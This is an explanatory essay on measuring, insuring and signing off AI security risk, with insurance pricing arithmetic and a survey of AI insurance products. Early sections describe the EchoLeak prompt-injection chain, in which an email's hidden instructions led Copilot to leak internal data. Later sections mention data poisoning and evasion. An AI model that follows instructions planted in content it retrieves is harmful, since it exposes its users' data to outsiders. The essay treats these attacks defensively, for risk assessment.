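# Measuring AI security risk: whether insurance, risk transfer and risk sign-off can be applied to machine-learning systems

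## How security risk is measured, accepted and transferred, and what machine learning changes

AI security risk is the possibility that an attack on a system containing a machine-learning model, or a related failure of that system, will cause somebody to lose money, data or service. Organisations routinely estimate ordinary security risk, reduce it where that is cheap enough, insure part of it, and have a named manager accept the rest. This routine was developed for software that people write line by line. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training on data, and people in security, insurance and government disagree about how much of the routine still applies.

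A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrates the disagreement. Copilot is an office assistant that runs on a large language model, which learns from text to produce text. Before it answers an employee's question, it retrieves relevant material from the employer's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email, it could follow the instructions and leak internal data to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. This type of attack is called prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them.

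According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both went public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no evidence that any attacker had used the flaw. Before the fix, as far as the discoverers knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented an attack (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

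Each of those customers was exposed for at least four months without knowing it. To report on the risk, a customer's security officer would need to estimate how likely it was that a criminal would find the flaw before Microsoft closed it, and what the stolen data would have cost. Public severity ratings are little help because they grade how bad a flaw is technically and include neither a number of incidents per year nor a sum of money. The ratings for this flaw also disagree. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, gives 9.3 out of 10, "critical", while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) carries a score of 7.5, "high", from the US vulnerability database.

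The company's insurer would also need to know whether an email that misleads an assistant counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under the policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this question about prompt injection generally. The insurer would need to know how many of its other customers run Copilot, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. It would also have to decide what to charge next year, based on a serious flaw that caused no known loss. Treating EchoLeak as a one-off would be a mistake, because Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, called it an extended variant of something already seen in a dozen products.

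### Four ways to treat a risk

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists four responses to a risk, taken from the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation can avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. For Copilot, avoidance would have meant leaving the assistant switched off. Reduction could have meant blocking its access to the most sensitive files, which would not have stopped EchoLeak but would have left less to steal. Transfer moves only the financial cost of a loss to another party, by insurance or by contract. An insurer can pay for lawyers and for letters to customers, but it cannot undo the leak. Acceptance means running the assistant knowing that something may go wrong.

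Most organisations combine these, and the risk left after they apply their safeguards is called residual risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) uses three definitions from COSO, a body that publishes a widely used framework for managing business risk. Inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces before management acts to reduce it. Target residual risk is the amount the organisation prefers to carry in pursuit of its aims, knowing that safeguards are or will be in place. Actual residual risk is the amount that remains after management has acted, and it should not exceed the target.

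Risk acceptance here means deciding to operate a system knowing its residual risk. It becomes a risk sign-off when a named person with the authority to decide records that decision. One example is the US government's authorization to operate, the formal approval that lets an information system run.

Comparing target and actual risk requires an estimate of the actual risk. An officer who signed off on Copilot in February 2025 would have used an estimate that omitted EchoLeak, because apparently only Aim and Microsoft knew about it. A sign-off can still be useful when some flaws are unknown. Officers routinely sign off on conventional software with undiscovered bugs, and they allow for those bugs based on experience of how often they surface and how much damage they cause. Officers have much less experience of this kind with systems like Copilot.

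### From a risk to a premium

Security teams usually keep a risk register, a running list of the things that could go wrong. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes documenting the likelihood and the impact of each threat event there. If both are numbers, multiplying them gives the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = frequency (events per year) × severity (cost per event)

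A firm that expects 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years, at $500,000 each has an expected annual loss of 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, the firm has about an 82% chance of losing nothing in a given year and about an 18% chance of losing $500,000 or more, so its loss in any actual year will never equal the $100,000 average.

The expected loss helps in deciding about safeguards. A filter that halves the frequency saves $50,000 a year on average, so it is well worth buying at $30,000 but hard to justify at $80,000. The expected loss is also the starting point for a premium. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a suitable premium into expected losses, a safety loading for fluctuations and estimation errors, and a loading for expenses. With a 40% loading for costs and capital, the firm in the example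 pays $140,000.

It therefore pays $40,000 a year more than it expects to lose, in order to replace an 18% chance of a very bad year with a fixed bill. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing half a million dollars may think this is well worth the price, but a large bank would probably keep the risk.

Both inputs have to be roughly right. If analysts can say only that the frequency is between 0.05 and 0.8, the same arithmetic gives a premium anywhere from $35,000 to $560,000. Severity can be just as hard to estimate. Biener and colleagues identified 994 cyber incidents in a database of publicly reported operational losses and found a mean loss of $40.5 million and a median of $1.87 million. Without the largest case, a $13.3 billion money-laundering affair at the Bank of China, the mean drops to about $27 million.

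This is one reason policies have limits. A policy with a limit of $50 million, the highest regular cover the researchers found among Swiss insurers, would have covered 92% of those incidents in full. The limit would also have kept the Bank of China case from dominating the insurer's loss figures. The customer bears any cost above the limit as residual risk.

### Why pooling works, and when it does not

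An insurer can carry a risk that frightens a single firm because it carries many of them. In the example, one firm's annual loss has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of about $224,000, more than twice the mean itself. Now let an insurer cover *n* such firms whose losses are independent. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of *n*. Dividing the total by *n* gives the average loss per policy, and the spread of that average is

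σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation for one firm. With 100 policies it falls to about $22,400. With 10,000 it is about $2,240, small beside the $40,000 loading in each premium, and the insurer can be fairly confident that premiums will cover claims.

Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, described the insurance company's paradox, in which an insurer takes over other people's uncertainties, must build stability out of them, and usually becomes more stable the more of them it accepts. Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, noted that the practice is much older than the mathematics, since the Talmud describes donkey drivers in a caravan insuring one another.

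That formula relies on losses being independent, which fails under accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Pooling also protects an insurer against bad luck but not against a bad estimate. If the true frequency is 0.4 instead of 0.2, each policy costs $200,000 a year in claims against a premium of $140,000, and selling more policies increases the loss. Insurers protect themselves against bad estimates in ways that buyers dislike. Biener and colleagues found that insurers unsure of average cyber losses set high deductibles (the part of each loss the customer pays) and low maximum cover, which left policies of little value to buyers.

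### What makes a risk insurable

The example so far has assumed that all firms face the same risk. In practice their risks differ, and firms know things about themselves that the insurer does not. When the insurer cannot tell customers apart, the riskiest tend to be the most eager to buy cover, which is called adverse selection. Suppose half the firms expect 0.1 incidents a year and the other half 0.3. The average is still 0.2 and the premium still $140,000. For the lower-risk firms that is nearly three times their expected loss of $50,000, and many will decline. If they all do, the insurer is left with customers whose expected claims are $150,000 each, and it has to raise the premium to $210,000 to restore its margin.

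Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. A company with generous cover might connect an AI assistant to its legal files sooner, or postpone a review of access permissions. Deductibles help limit moral hazard because the customer still pays part of the loss. Insurers can also inspect customers before the sale and charge careless ones more, which helps with adverse selection.

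Early evidence of adverse selection in cyber insurance was thin. Biener and colleagues cite some evidence that firms were more likely to buy cover after an attack. That fits the theory, although a firm that has just been attacked may also have improved its defences. They concluded that the adverse selection hypothesis had no empirical support at the time.

Insurers and economists combine these considerations in a checklist that goes back to a 1982 book by Berliner. Leung and colleagues use a condensed version with six criteria, listed below with what each would mean for a flaw like EchoLeak.

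| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to a flaw like EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss is accidental from the customer's side | An attacker acts on purpose, but the customer does not choose the attack |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate probability and severity | A serious flaw without known losses yields no frequency |
| Independence | One customer's loss does not bring others with it | Every customer used the same Microsoft service |
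| Bounded maximum loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | A policy limit caps the payment, though not the customer's harm |
| Economic feasibility | Both sides can live with the premium | A vague estimate pushes up the loading |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | The customer neither causes the loss nor stops taking care | Customers had no setting that would have prevented it, so carelessness mattered less than usual |

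Berliner started with nine criteria. Leung and colleagues list eight, leaving out legal restrictions, the requirement that the law permit the cover. Biener and colleagues print a table of nine, and *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* also credits Berliner with nine.

The omission matters in practice because many countries forbid insurance against regulatory fines. A company that leaks personal data through an AI assistant may therefore be unable to insure part of the bill, even if an insurer can estimate it well. Berliner's criterion on unequal information also covers both adverse selection and moral hazard, but only moral hazard is named among the six criteria in the condensed version.

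A risk can fail some of the criteria on the checklist and still be insured. When Biener and colleagues applied all nine to conventional cyber risk, they rated three as problematic: randomness of loss, unequal information and cover limits. Insurers were selling cyber cover anyway, and an industry survey they cite put US premiums at $1.3 billion a year, growing by 10–25% annually. When a risk fails a criterion, insurers usually charge more, lower the limit or add exclusions, and only sometimes refuse to sell cover. Conventional cyber risk is therefore a lenient benchmark for AI, because it doesn't meet the criteria well either.

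### What a learned component changes

Much of Copilot is conventional software that fetches documents, checks permissions and displays answers. Its language model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique" compared with those of traditional software. Testing is the first difficulty in estimating a frequency and a severity for a risk register.

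A tester can check a payroll program against the tax tables, but a learned component has no full specification to test against, because nobody can write down the right response to every email an assistant might read. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on conventional systems in which the attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input field. Programmers can deal with SQL injection by forcing the input into a strict format. Reddy and Gujral point out that this remedy does not work for prompt injection. Natural language has no strict format, and a language model treats all its input as potential instructions. A tester can therefore show only that a model resisted the attacks that were tried, which is much weaker than showing that it meets a specification.

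Language models also commonly generate text partly at random, so the same attack message can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no successes and recording the system as safe. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Repair also differs. An engineer who finds a bug in conventional code can change the faulty lines. A large language model's behaviour is spread over billions of numerical settings, so there is no line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, which may disrupt behaviour that was fine before, or build restrictions around it. Microsoft seems to have relied at least partly on restrictions. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip some links and images from incoming content. They also mention reported options to stop Copilot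 from using external communications in certain contexts, which make it somewhat less useful.

EchoLeak was a chain of flaws, which Ravia describes as a mixture of traditional web vulnerabilities and prompt injection. Engineers can patch the traditional vulnerabilities in the usual way, and breaking any necessary link stops that attack but does not prevent others. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a separate chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that could have let an attacker steal emails and files after a single click, as The Next Web reported. An officer who set the frequency of data-theft flaws in Copilot to zero after the May 2025 fix would have been wrong within about a year, whether or not the two chains shared a cause.

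The risk from an AI system also changes over time. Leung and colleagues list model drift among their threats, meaning that the data a model receives in use diverges from its training data and its performance declines unnoticed. NIST warns that some AI risks may be latent at first and increase as systems adapt, so early and later measurements can differ. It adds that a deployer, the organisation putting the system to use, may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. Suppliers also change their products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the EchoLeak flaw as affecting an exclusively hosted service, one that runs on the supplier's machines, which is why the fix reached all users without any action on their part. A supplier can deliver a new model in the same way, and a company's earlier risk estimate then describes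 a system it no longer uses.

Conventional software has these problems too, though mostly to a lesser degree. Its specifications are often vague, and cloud software updates itself overnight. Biener and colleagues warned in 2015 that cyber risk changes with technology, sometimes suddenly, and that historical data can mislead. But after a small change to ordinary code, an engineer can usually work out which functions it affects and retest those. Retraining a model may change its behavior anywhere, so earlier tests lose much of their value as evidence.

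Learned components can also be attacked in ways other than prompt injection. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, as when a malicious file passes for a harmless one. These were the established concerns in 2020, when the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, put them at the top of the list in its architectural risk analysis of machine-learning systems. Prompt injection came to researchers' attention later; Reddy and Gujral trace an early classification of it to 2022. A risk register that was thorough by 2020 standards could therefore have omitted prompt injection, the attack behind EchoLeak.

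Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks, including data poisoning, even when nobody can yet measure them. A security officer can do this by entering the risk in the register and leaving the likelihood blank, but an insurer covering the risk has to estimate its likelihood to set a premium.

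## The case for insuring AI systems now

People who want insurers to sell AI cover now would use tests to estimate how likely a system is to fail. Before selling a policy, the insurer or a hired tester would attack the system, run it through simulated work, and record how often and how badly it failed. The insurer would base the premium on those results and rely less on loss records than it does for fire or car insurance.

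*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case most fully. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells insurance for AI systems. The 36 co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout takes responsibility for every claim in the paper. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems built on large language models. An agent takes a general instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. It can, for example, place orders, move money or change software.

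Insurers usually enter a new market with low limits, collect claims, and raise the limits as their statistics improve. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents. Claims data can take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices, and they estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, year-old claims would come from agents that could finish tasks only about an eighth as long as current agents can.

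Trout and colleagues add that insurers already carry much of this risk. Most business policies don't mention AI and may therefore cover AI losses by default, which is known as silent AI coverage. By March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced. An insurer can remove this exposure by adding an exclusion, a clause that withdraws cover for a class of loss. Trout and colleagues call that prudent, but it leaves customers to bear the losses alone. They want affirmative coverage, in which policies explicitly cover specified AI losses, and they think a large company could buy billions of dollars of it by 2030.

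Another part of the case is about incentives. By some estimates the UK alone has more than 500 firms offering to check AI systems, and such a firm usually collects its fee whether or not its verdict turns out to be right. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a system. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how this could spread good practice. A small AI vendor needs insurance to win contracts with large companies, and to get the insurance it has to install the safeguards the insurer asks for. (Dattani and Kvist are co-founders of AIUC.)

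AIUC also estimates that $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on what insurers do. This figure deserves little weight because AIUC's analysts assumed, and didn't measure, how much insurance would affect the country's readiness for AI. They took an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will add 5.4% to US output, and assumed that the gain rises and falls with the Fund's index of how prepared a country is for AI. They then calculated the gain with the US score lowered from 0.77 to 0.71 and again with it raised to 0.79. The two results differ by about $205 billion.

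### The eight components

Trout and colleagues don't think insurers can sell much cover based on tests alone. They propose an "insurance stack" with eight parts.

| Component | What insurers would do | Earlier example they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool records of failures and near misses in a standard format | Anaesthetists' study of malpractice claims |
| Accumulation research | Model events that hit many customers at once, and fund ways to contain them | Hurricane and earthquake models |
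| Standards | Support detailed, auditable minimum requirements | Underwriters Laboratories |
| Contract design | Agree on what policies cover, exclude and count as one event | Years of disputes over vague cyber wording |
| Risk selection | Audit and test applicants, and turn away bad risks | Fire-protection scores for US towns |
| Pricing | Charge by test results, usage and safeguards | Safety discounts for nuclear plants |
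| Monitoring | Retest customers during the policy and help them fix faults | Cyber insurers' continuous scanning |
| Incident response and claims | Contain the failure, investigate it, and pay or refuse | Cyber insurers' 24-hour hotlines |

Several of these are useless without the others. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate with a foundation model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the general-purpose model underneath many products. If an agent gives a customer false information, the insurer's claims adjuster can apply that exclusion only after working out whether the error came from the underlying model or from the policyholder's poor configuration. That could mean rerunning the same prompts on the bare model, checking any extra training data the policyholder used, and reading the agent's instructions. The adjuster can do none of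 this unless the policyholder kept logs, and policyholders will keep logs only if a standard or the policy requires it.

The same exclusion could remove much of the coverage buyers want. With EchoLeak, payment would depend on whether the flaw counted as a failure of the model provider, the product built on the model, or both.

The plan includes sharing incident data, but insurers in new markets tend to guard their claims records because the records help them price policies better than competitors. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data goes stale within months, so insurers gain little by hoarding it. But stale data is also less useful in a shared database. Pooling probably makes more sense for learning how agents fail and what failures cost, since these change more slowly than the frequency of failures.

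Monitoring would come in two stages. At first, auditors would check policyholders in depth each year and repeat the technical tests about every quarter. Later, cloud companies and foundation model providers would pass insurers data on how customers use their systems, such as which tools an agent calls and whether the customer has switched off the provider's content filter. This data would make small policies affordable to write. Insurers would also rely on model providers for evidence in disputes over whether the provider's model was at fault.

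### From test results to a premium

The pricing method starts from the same idea as the risk register. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula, which in slightly shortened labels is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms make up the expected loss. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, ideally measured from usage data rather than guessed from company size. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until claims statistics mature, insurers would estimate it from performance evaluations, in which testers give the system realistic work and count failures.

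To estimate how large losses could be, insurers can use some figures from incidents without AI, since a data leak or bad financial advice costs much the same whether a person or an AI system caused it. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, helps insurers estimate the worst plausible loss. That loss is smaller if testers try hard and cannot get an agent to reveal customer records or make an unauthorised payment.

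The insurer then adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, and for the sector. Trout and colleagues would charge less for a system whose defence blocks an attack by design than for one with a filter that a clever attacker can get round, and more for an agent in financial services than for the same agent managing a shop's stock. Finally, the insurer adds a loading for accumulation risk, then a profit margin.

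Here is the calculation for an online retailer whose agent answers customers and issues refunds. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Invented figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 million conversations a year | |
| Probability | 1 failure per 100,000 conversations | 20 failures a year |
| Severity | $5,000 per failure on average | $100,000 |
| System | × 0.8, because staff approve large refunds | $80,000 |
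| Sector | × 0.9, for retail | $72,000 |
| Accumulation | × 1.25 | $90,000 |
| Profit margin | 10%, so divide by 0.9 | $100,000 |

Suppose a lender has the same usage, failure rate and severity, but its agent moves money without human approval. If the insurer sets the system factor at 1.2 and the sector factor at 1.5, the lender's premium is $250,000. Adding human approval would lower the system factor to 0.8 and save the lender about $83,000 a year. Trout and colleagues want discounts to work this way, and they cite actual discounts of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and 25% in cyber insurance.

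The method has some gaps, even as a sketch. If the testers ran the retailer's agent with its refund approvals switched on, the failure rate already reflects them, and the 0.8 discount counts them twice. The system factor should cover only what the tests don't measure, such as good logs that shorten an incident. The formula also has no separate term for expenses, although testing each customer by hand is expensive. Finally, multiplying by an accumulation factor gives a careful customer a smaller charge for a shared failure, although its safeguards may not help when its model provider goes down.

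The formula's treatment of attackers is a bigger problem. Its probability comes from performance evaluations, which simulate normal conditions, while red teaming mostly informs the severity. Neither measures how many criminals will try to attack the system. A good red team might have found EchoLeak and shown how much data it exposed, but could not have told an insurer how likely an attack was. The formula therefore handles an agent's ordinary mistakes better than deliberate attacks on the agent. Even for mistakes, it assumes that test scores predict losses, which is disputed.

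### What insurers already sell

The oldest current product is aiSure, from the reinsurer Munich Re. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. In the basic arrangement, a vendor guarantees its customers that a model will perform to a certain level. If the model falls short, Munich Re pays the compensation the vendor owes. The company also covers firms for losses from their own models, and for lawsuits over matters such as discrimination or copyright.

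Before cover starts, Munich Re's staff examine how the vendor builds, updates and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform.

Insuring a narrow model's error rate can work well. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* describes a model that sorts card transactions into fraudulent and genuine, and gets 10% wrong on data it has not seen. If it sorts 10,000 transactions independently and nothing else changes, its observed error rate will fall between about 9.4% and 10.6% in 95 cases out of 100. An insurer could promise to pay if the rate goes above 12% and be fairly confident that it would seldom have to.

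The risk is that the inputs drift or that the right answer for a given input changes, which a presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, describes as concept drift. For example, a pattern of purchases that used to be innocent may now indicate fraud. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause concept drift because they profit from making their transactions look genuine.

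An academic model from the same year shows how an insurer might allow for such uncertainty. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, considered a program that diagnoses infections. They wrote the total loss as

loss = number of users × (loss from errors + loss from uncertainty)

where the company can reduce the first kind of loss by collecting more training data, and nobody can control the second. The number of users matters because software spreads mistakes quickly. They cite figures of 0.744 minutes for an AI to read a scan and 3.623 minutes for a doctor, so one faulty machine could misdiagnose almost five times as many patients in the same period. The insurer cannot see how much effort the company puts in, which creates moral hazard, and their model lets the insurer respond by covering only part of each loss. They would also adjust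 the premium as people learn more about the technology. They treat attacks separately, as a matter for cyber insurance.

The version of aiSure sold through the insurer Mosaic makes the same distinction. It covers up to €15 million, and The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that it pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy target, but not after a cyberattack or an outage. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes it as an addition to ordinary cyber policies, which still cover data breaches. It would not have helped a Copilot customer whose files leaked through EchoLeak. aiSure is closer to security insurance when the product it guarantees is a security tool. Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists the example of BforeAI, whose software predicts which web domains will launch attacks and comes with a performance guarantee.

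Armilla's policy is closer to ordinary liability insurance. It covers losses from AI underperformance, hallucinations (confident false statements), other inaccuracies and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Armilla launched the policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues.

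AIUC offers the highest limit of the three, up to $50 million, and its product is the closest to what Trout and colleagues recommend. Customers must first pass an audit against AIUC-1, a standard AIUC itself maintains. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, according to a guide by ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice agents. ElevenLabs's own agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories when the company sought cover for them. ElevenLabs's announcement doesn't include how many of those tests the agents failed. AIUC-1 tests include prompt injection, the type of attack behind EchoLeak, so this cover deals with it directly, unlike the Mosaic product.

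ElevenLabs also says that companies can now insure its agents "just like any other employee". Trout and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the comparison. Fraudsters can trick employees too, but employers don't change how all their staff think at once. A single change to ElevenLabs's agents could make many of them easier to trick on the same day.

Trout and colleagues, who disclose a conflict of interest, compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. On hallucinations, AIUC-1 is stricter than ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and makes certification depend on passing outside tests, while ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and requires organisations only to define and document how they check their systems. AIUC-1 is also more work for the customer, and its requirements change more often. AIUC revises it every quarter, whereas ISO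 42001 is probably revised every five years.

AIUC's position complicates the argument about incentives. Leung and colleagues classify both AIUC and Armilla as managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while insurers pay the claims. Such a firm normally earns commission on its sales. Unless its contract ties the commission to claims, it can gain by approving a customer it should have rejected. The insurers behind it can withdraw their backing if claims are high, but they would find out only after the losses.

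### Newer products and missing claims

Several other insurers have entered the market. Testudo began selling in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI, and its policy covers them when somebody sues. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a product for small businesses in March, and the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. In October the San Francisco start-up Harbor raised $10 million. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). That would combine risk reduction and risk transfer in one product, and Harbor would see its customers' failures as they happened instead of a year later.

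Some of this cover is narrower than it sounds. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, including cover for data poisoning. But CSIS points out that the added cover applies only to companies developing or deploying their own generative models, not those using an outside service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a model that its customer controls, but most businesses are more like the Copilot customers, who could not inspect the model even if their insurer asked them to.

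Leung and colleagues tried to measure how much each product covers by checking public statements against a list of 55 AI threats. AIUC is marketed as covering 44 of them, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and aiSure, the product with the longest history, only 12. These are marketing claims, and the researchers warn that actual policy wording would support far fewer.

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether the prices are right. Munich Re publishes examples of what aiSure would pay for, but its product pages give no figure for what it has paid since 2018. Armilla and AIUC have apparently not published any paid claims either, but their policies are too new for an absence of claims to mean much, because lawsuits take years. Munich Re, by contrast, has eight years of records from pricing AI models on technical assessments, so comparing its expected and actual claims would be about the best available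 test of the whole approach. That comparison would cover only accuracy guarantees, though, so it would not show whether the approach works for attacks.

Trout and colleagues say that today's maximum coverage limit of $50 million is one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest companies will need, and that the products are expensive and often narrow. They think these early policies are valuable mainly because insurers who sell them learn where AI losses occur.

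### How much did insurers improve safety in the past?

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Its mark became an informal condition for getting insurance, and lawmakers later wrote its standards into legally binding codes. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts the main US model codes, in 1896, according to CSIS.

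The figures Trout and colleagues give for UL are much more recent. In 1996 UL issued a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and three years later the US electrical code required it. House fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. These are national totals, so they don't show how homes with the device compared with homes without it. Because insurers no longer fund UL and the code made the device compulsory, the example is better evidence for technical standards backed by law than for insurance, although insurers deserve credit for creating the institutions.

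The anaesthesia case looks more impressive. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers study insurers' files on settled claims to find out what went wrong and recommend better practice. Anaesthetists who adopted the recommendations paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say that many people regard the project as a major cause of this fall.

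It was probably one cause among several. Devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood came into routine use during the 1980s, and they would have saved lives without any insurer's involvement. Claims files don't show how many operations went well, so the project could not measure the death rate. Trout and colleagues report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%, but that share would also fall if patients brought more claims for minor injuries. Insurers clearly contributed the files, which nobody else had, and a financial reward for following the advice, while the doctors' own society supplied much of the rest.

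Nuclear power is the closest precedent for pricing without loss records. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, which Trout and colleagues credit to the insurers' engineers and site inspections. This supports the idea that experts can estimate a risk by examining the technology. But an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be wrong by a factor of two, which was enough to turn a 40% loading into a loss in the earlier pooling example.

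The improvement in nuclear safety is harder to credit to insurers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realised how much of their own loss was uninsured. Backed by an insurer they owned, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. Serious incidents then declined sharply, but regulators had also tightened their rules after the accident, and every operator had just seen how one bad plant could harm the whole industry. The insurer helped sustain the arrangement by charging safer plants less, but it isn't clear that it did more than that.

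The evidence from car safety has a similar problem. Trout and colleagues say that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, known for its crash tests, contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Insurers founded it in 1959, so it can't have contributed to the decline before then. The evidence on rollovers is more convincing. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and much of that reduction came from design changes that the institute's ratings prompted.

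Insurers have sometimes made technologies safer, usually alongside regulators, professional bodies and manufacturers. Whether they can do so again with AI depends partly on speed. UL began investigating the spark-detecting device in 1995, and the electrical code required it in 1999. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four months, it would double twelve times in that period. Trout and colleagues see the faster pace as an advantage, because the cycle of building, using and learning takes about eight months for agents, compared with roughly ten years for cars. Insurers could therefore learn faster, but what they learned would also go out of date sooner than it did in anaesthesia, where a ten-year-old claim was still useful because human bodies had not changed.

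Someone also has to notice the failures. A death under anaesthetic or a burned house is obvious, but an agent can keep producing plausible wrong answers undetected. The law must also make somebody pay for the harm. In Trout and colleagues' factory example, injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after lawmakers had clarified employers' liability and made insurance for injured workers compulsory. Courts have yet to settle much of the equivalent law for AI.

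The precedents are least applicable to AI security. Electrical faults don't adapt to UL standards, but people who write prompt injections can study AIUC-1 and look for ways round it. Cyber insurance is the obvious precedent involving human attackers, and scholars are generally sceptical that it has made its customers more secure. Trout and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" the criminal misuse of AI systems.

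## The case for excluding AI losses until they can be priced

Many large insurers, faced with the same shortage of loss records, want to exclude AI losses from their ordinary business policies now. They may sell separate cover once they can estimate what it should cost.

Their argument starts with premiums they have already collected. Insurers base the price of a policy largely on past claims, and those claims come mostly from years when few customers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS. (General liability is the standard business policy for injury or damage to other people.)

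Suppose an insurer has 10,000 such policies at $5,000 each and expects claims of $4,000 per policy. The other $1,000 pays for staff, capital and profit. If AI adds one $200,000 claim a year for every 200 customers, the insurer pays 50 extra claims totaling $10 million, which uses up its whole margin. These figures are invented, but they show why silent AI coverage worries insurers even if AI claims are rare.

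To raise its premiums, the insurer would have to know by how much. If its analysts can only estimate that there will be between one extra claim per 1,000 customers and one per 50, the added cost could be anywhere from $2 million to $40 million. Regulators also require insurers to hold capital against bad years. In the European Union, the standard is enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. An insurer that calculates this amount with its own model has to allow for the upper part of the range, and its shareholders expect a return on that capital whether or not the claims arrive. If the insurer underestimates the claims, paying them reduces its capital. Adding an exclusion avoids both problems and costs very little.

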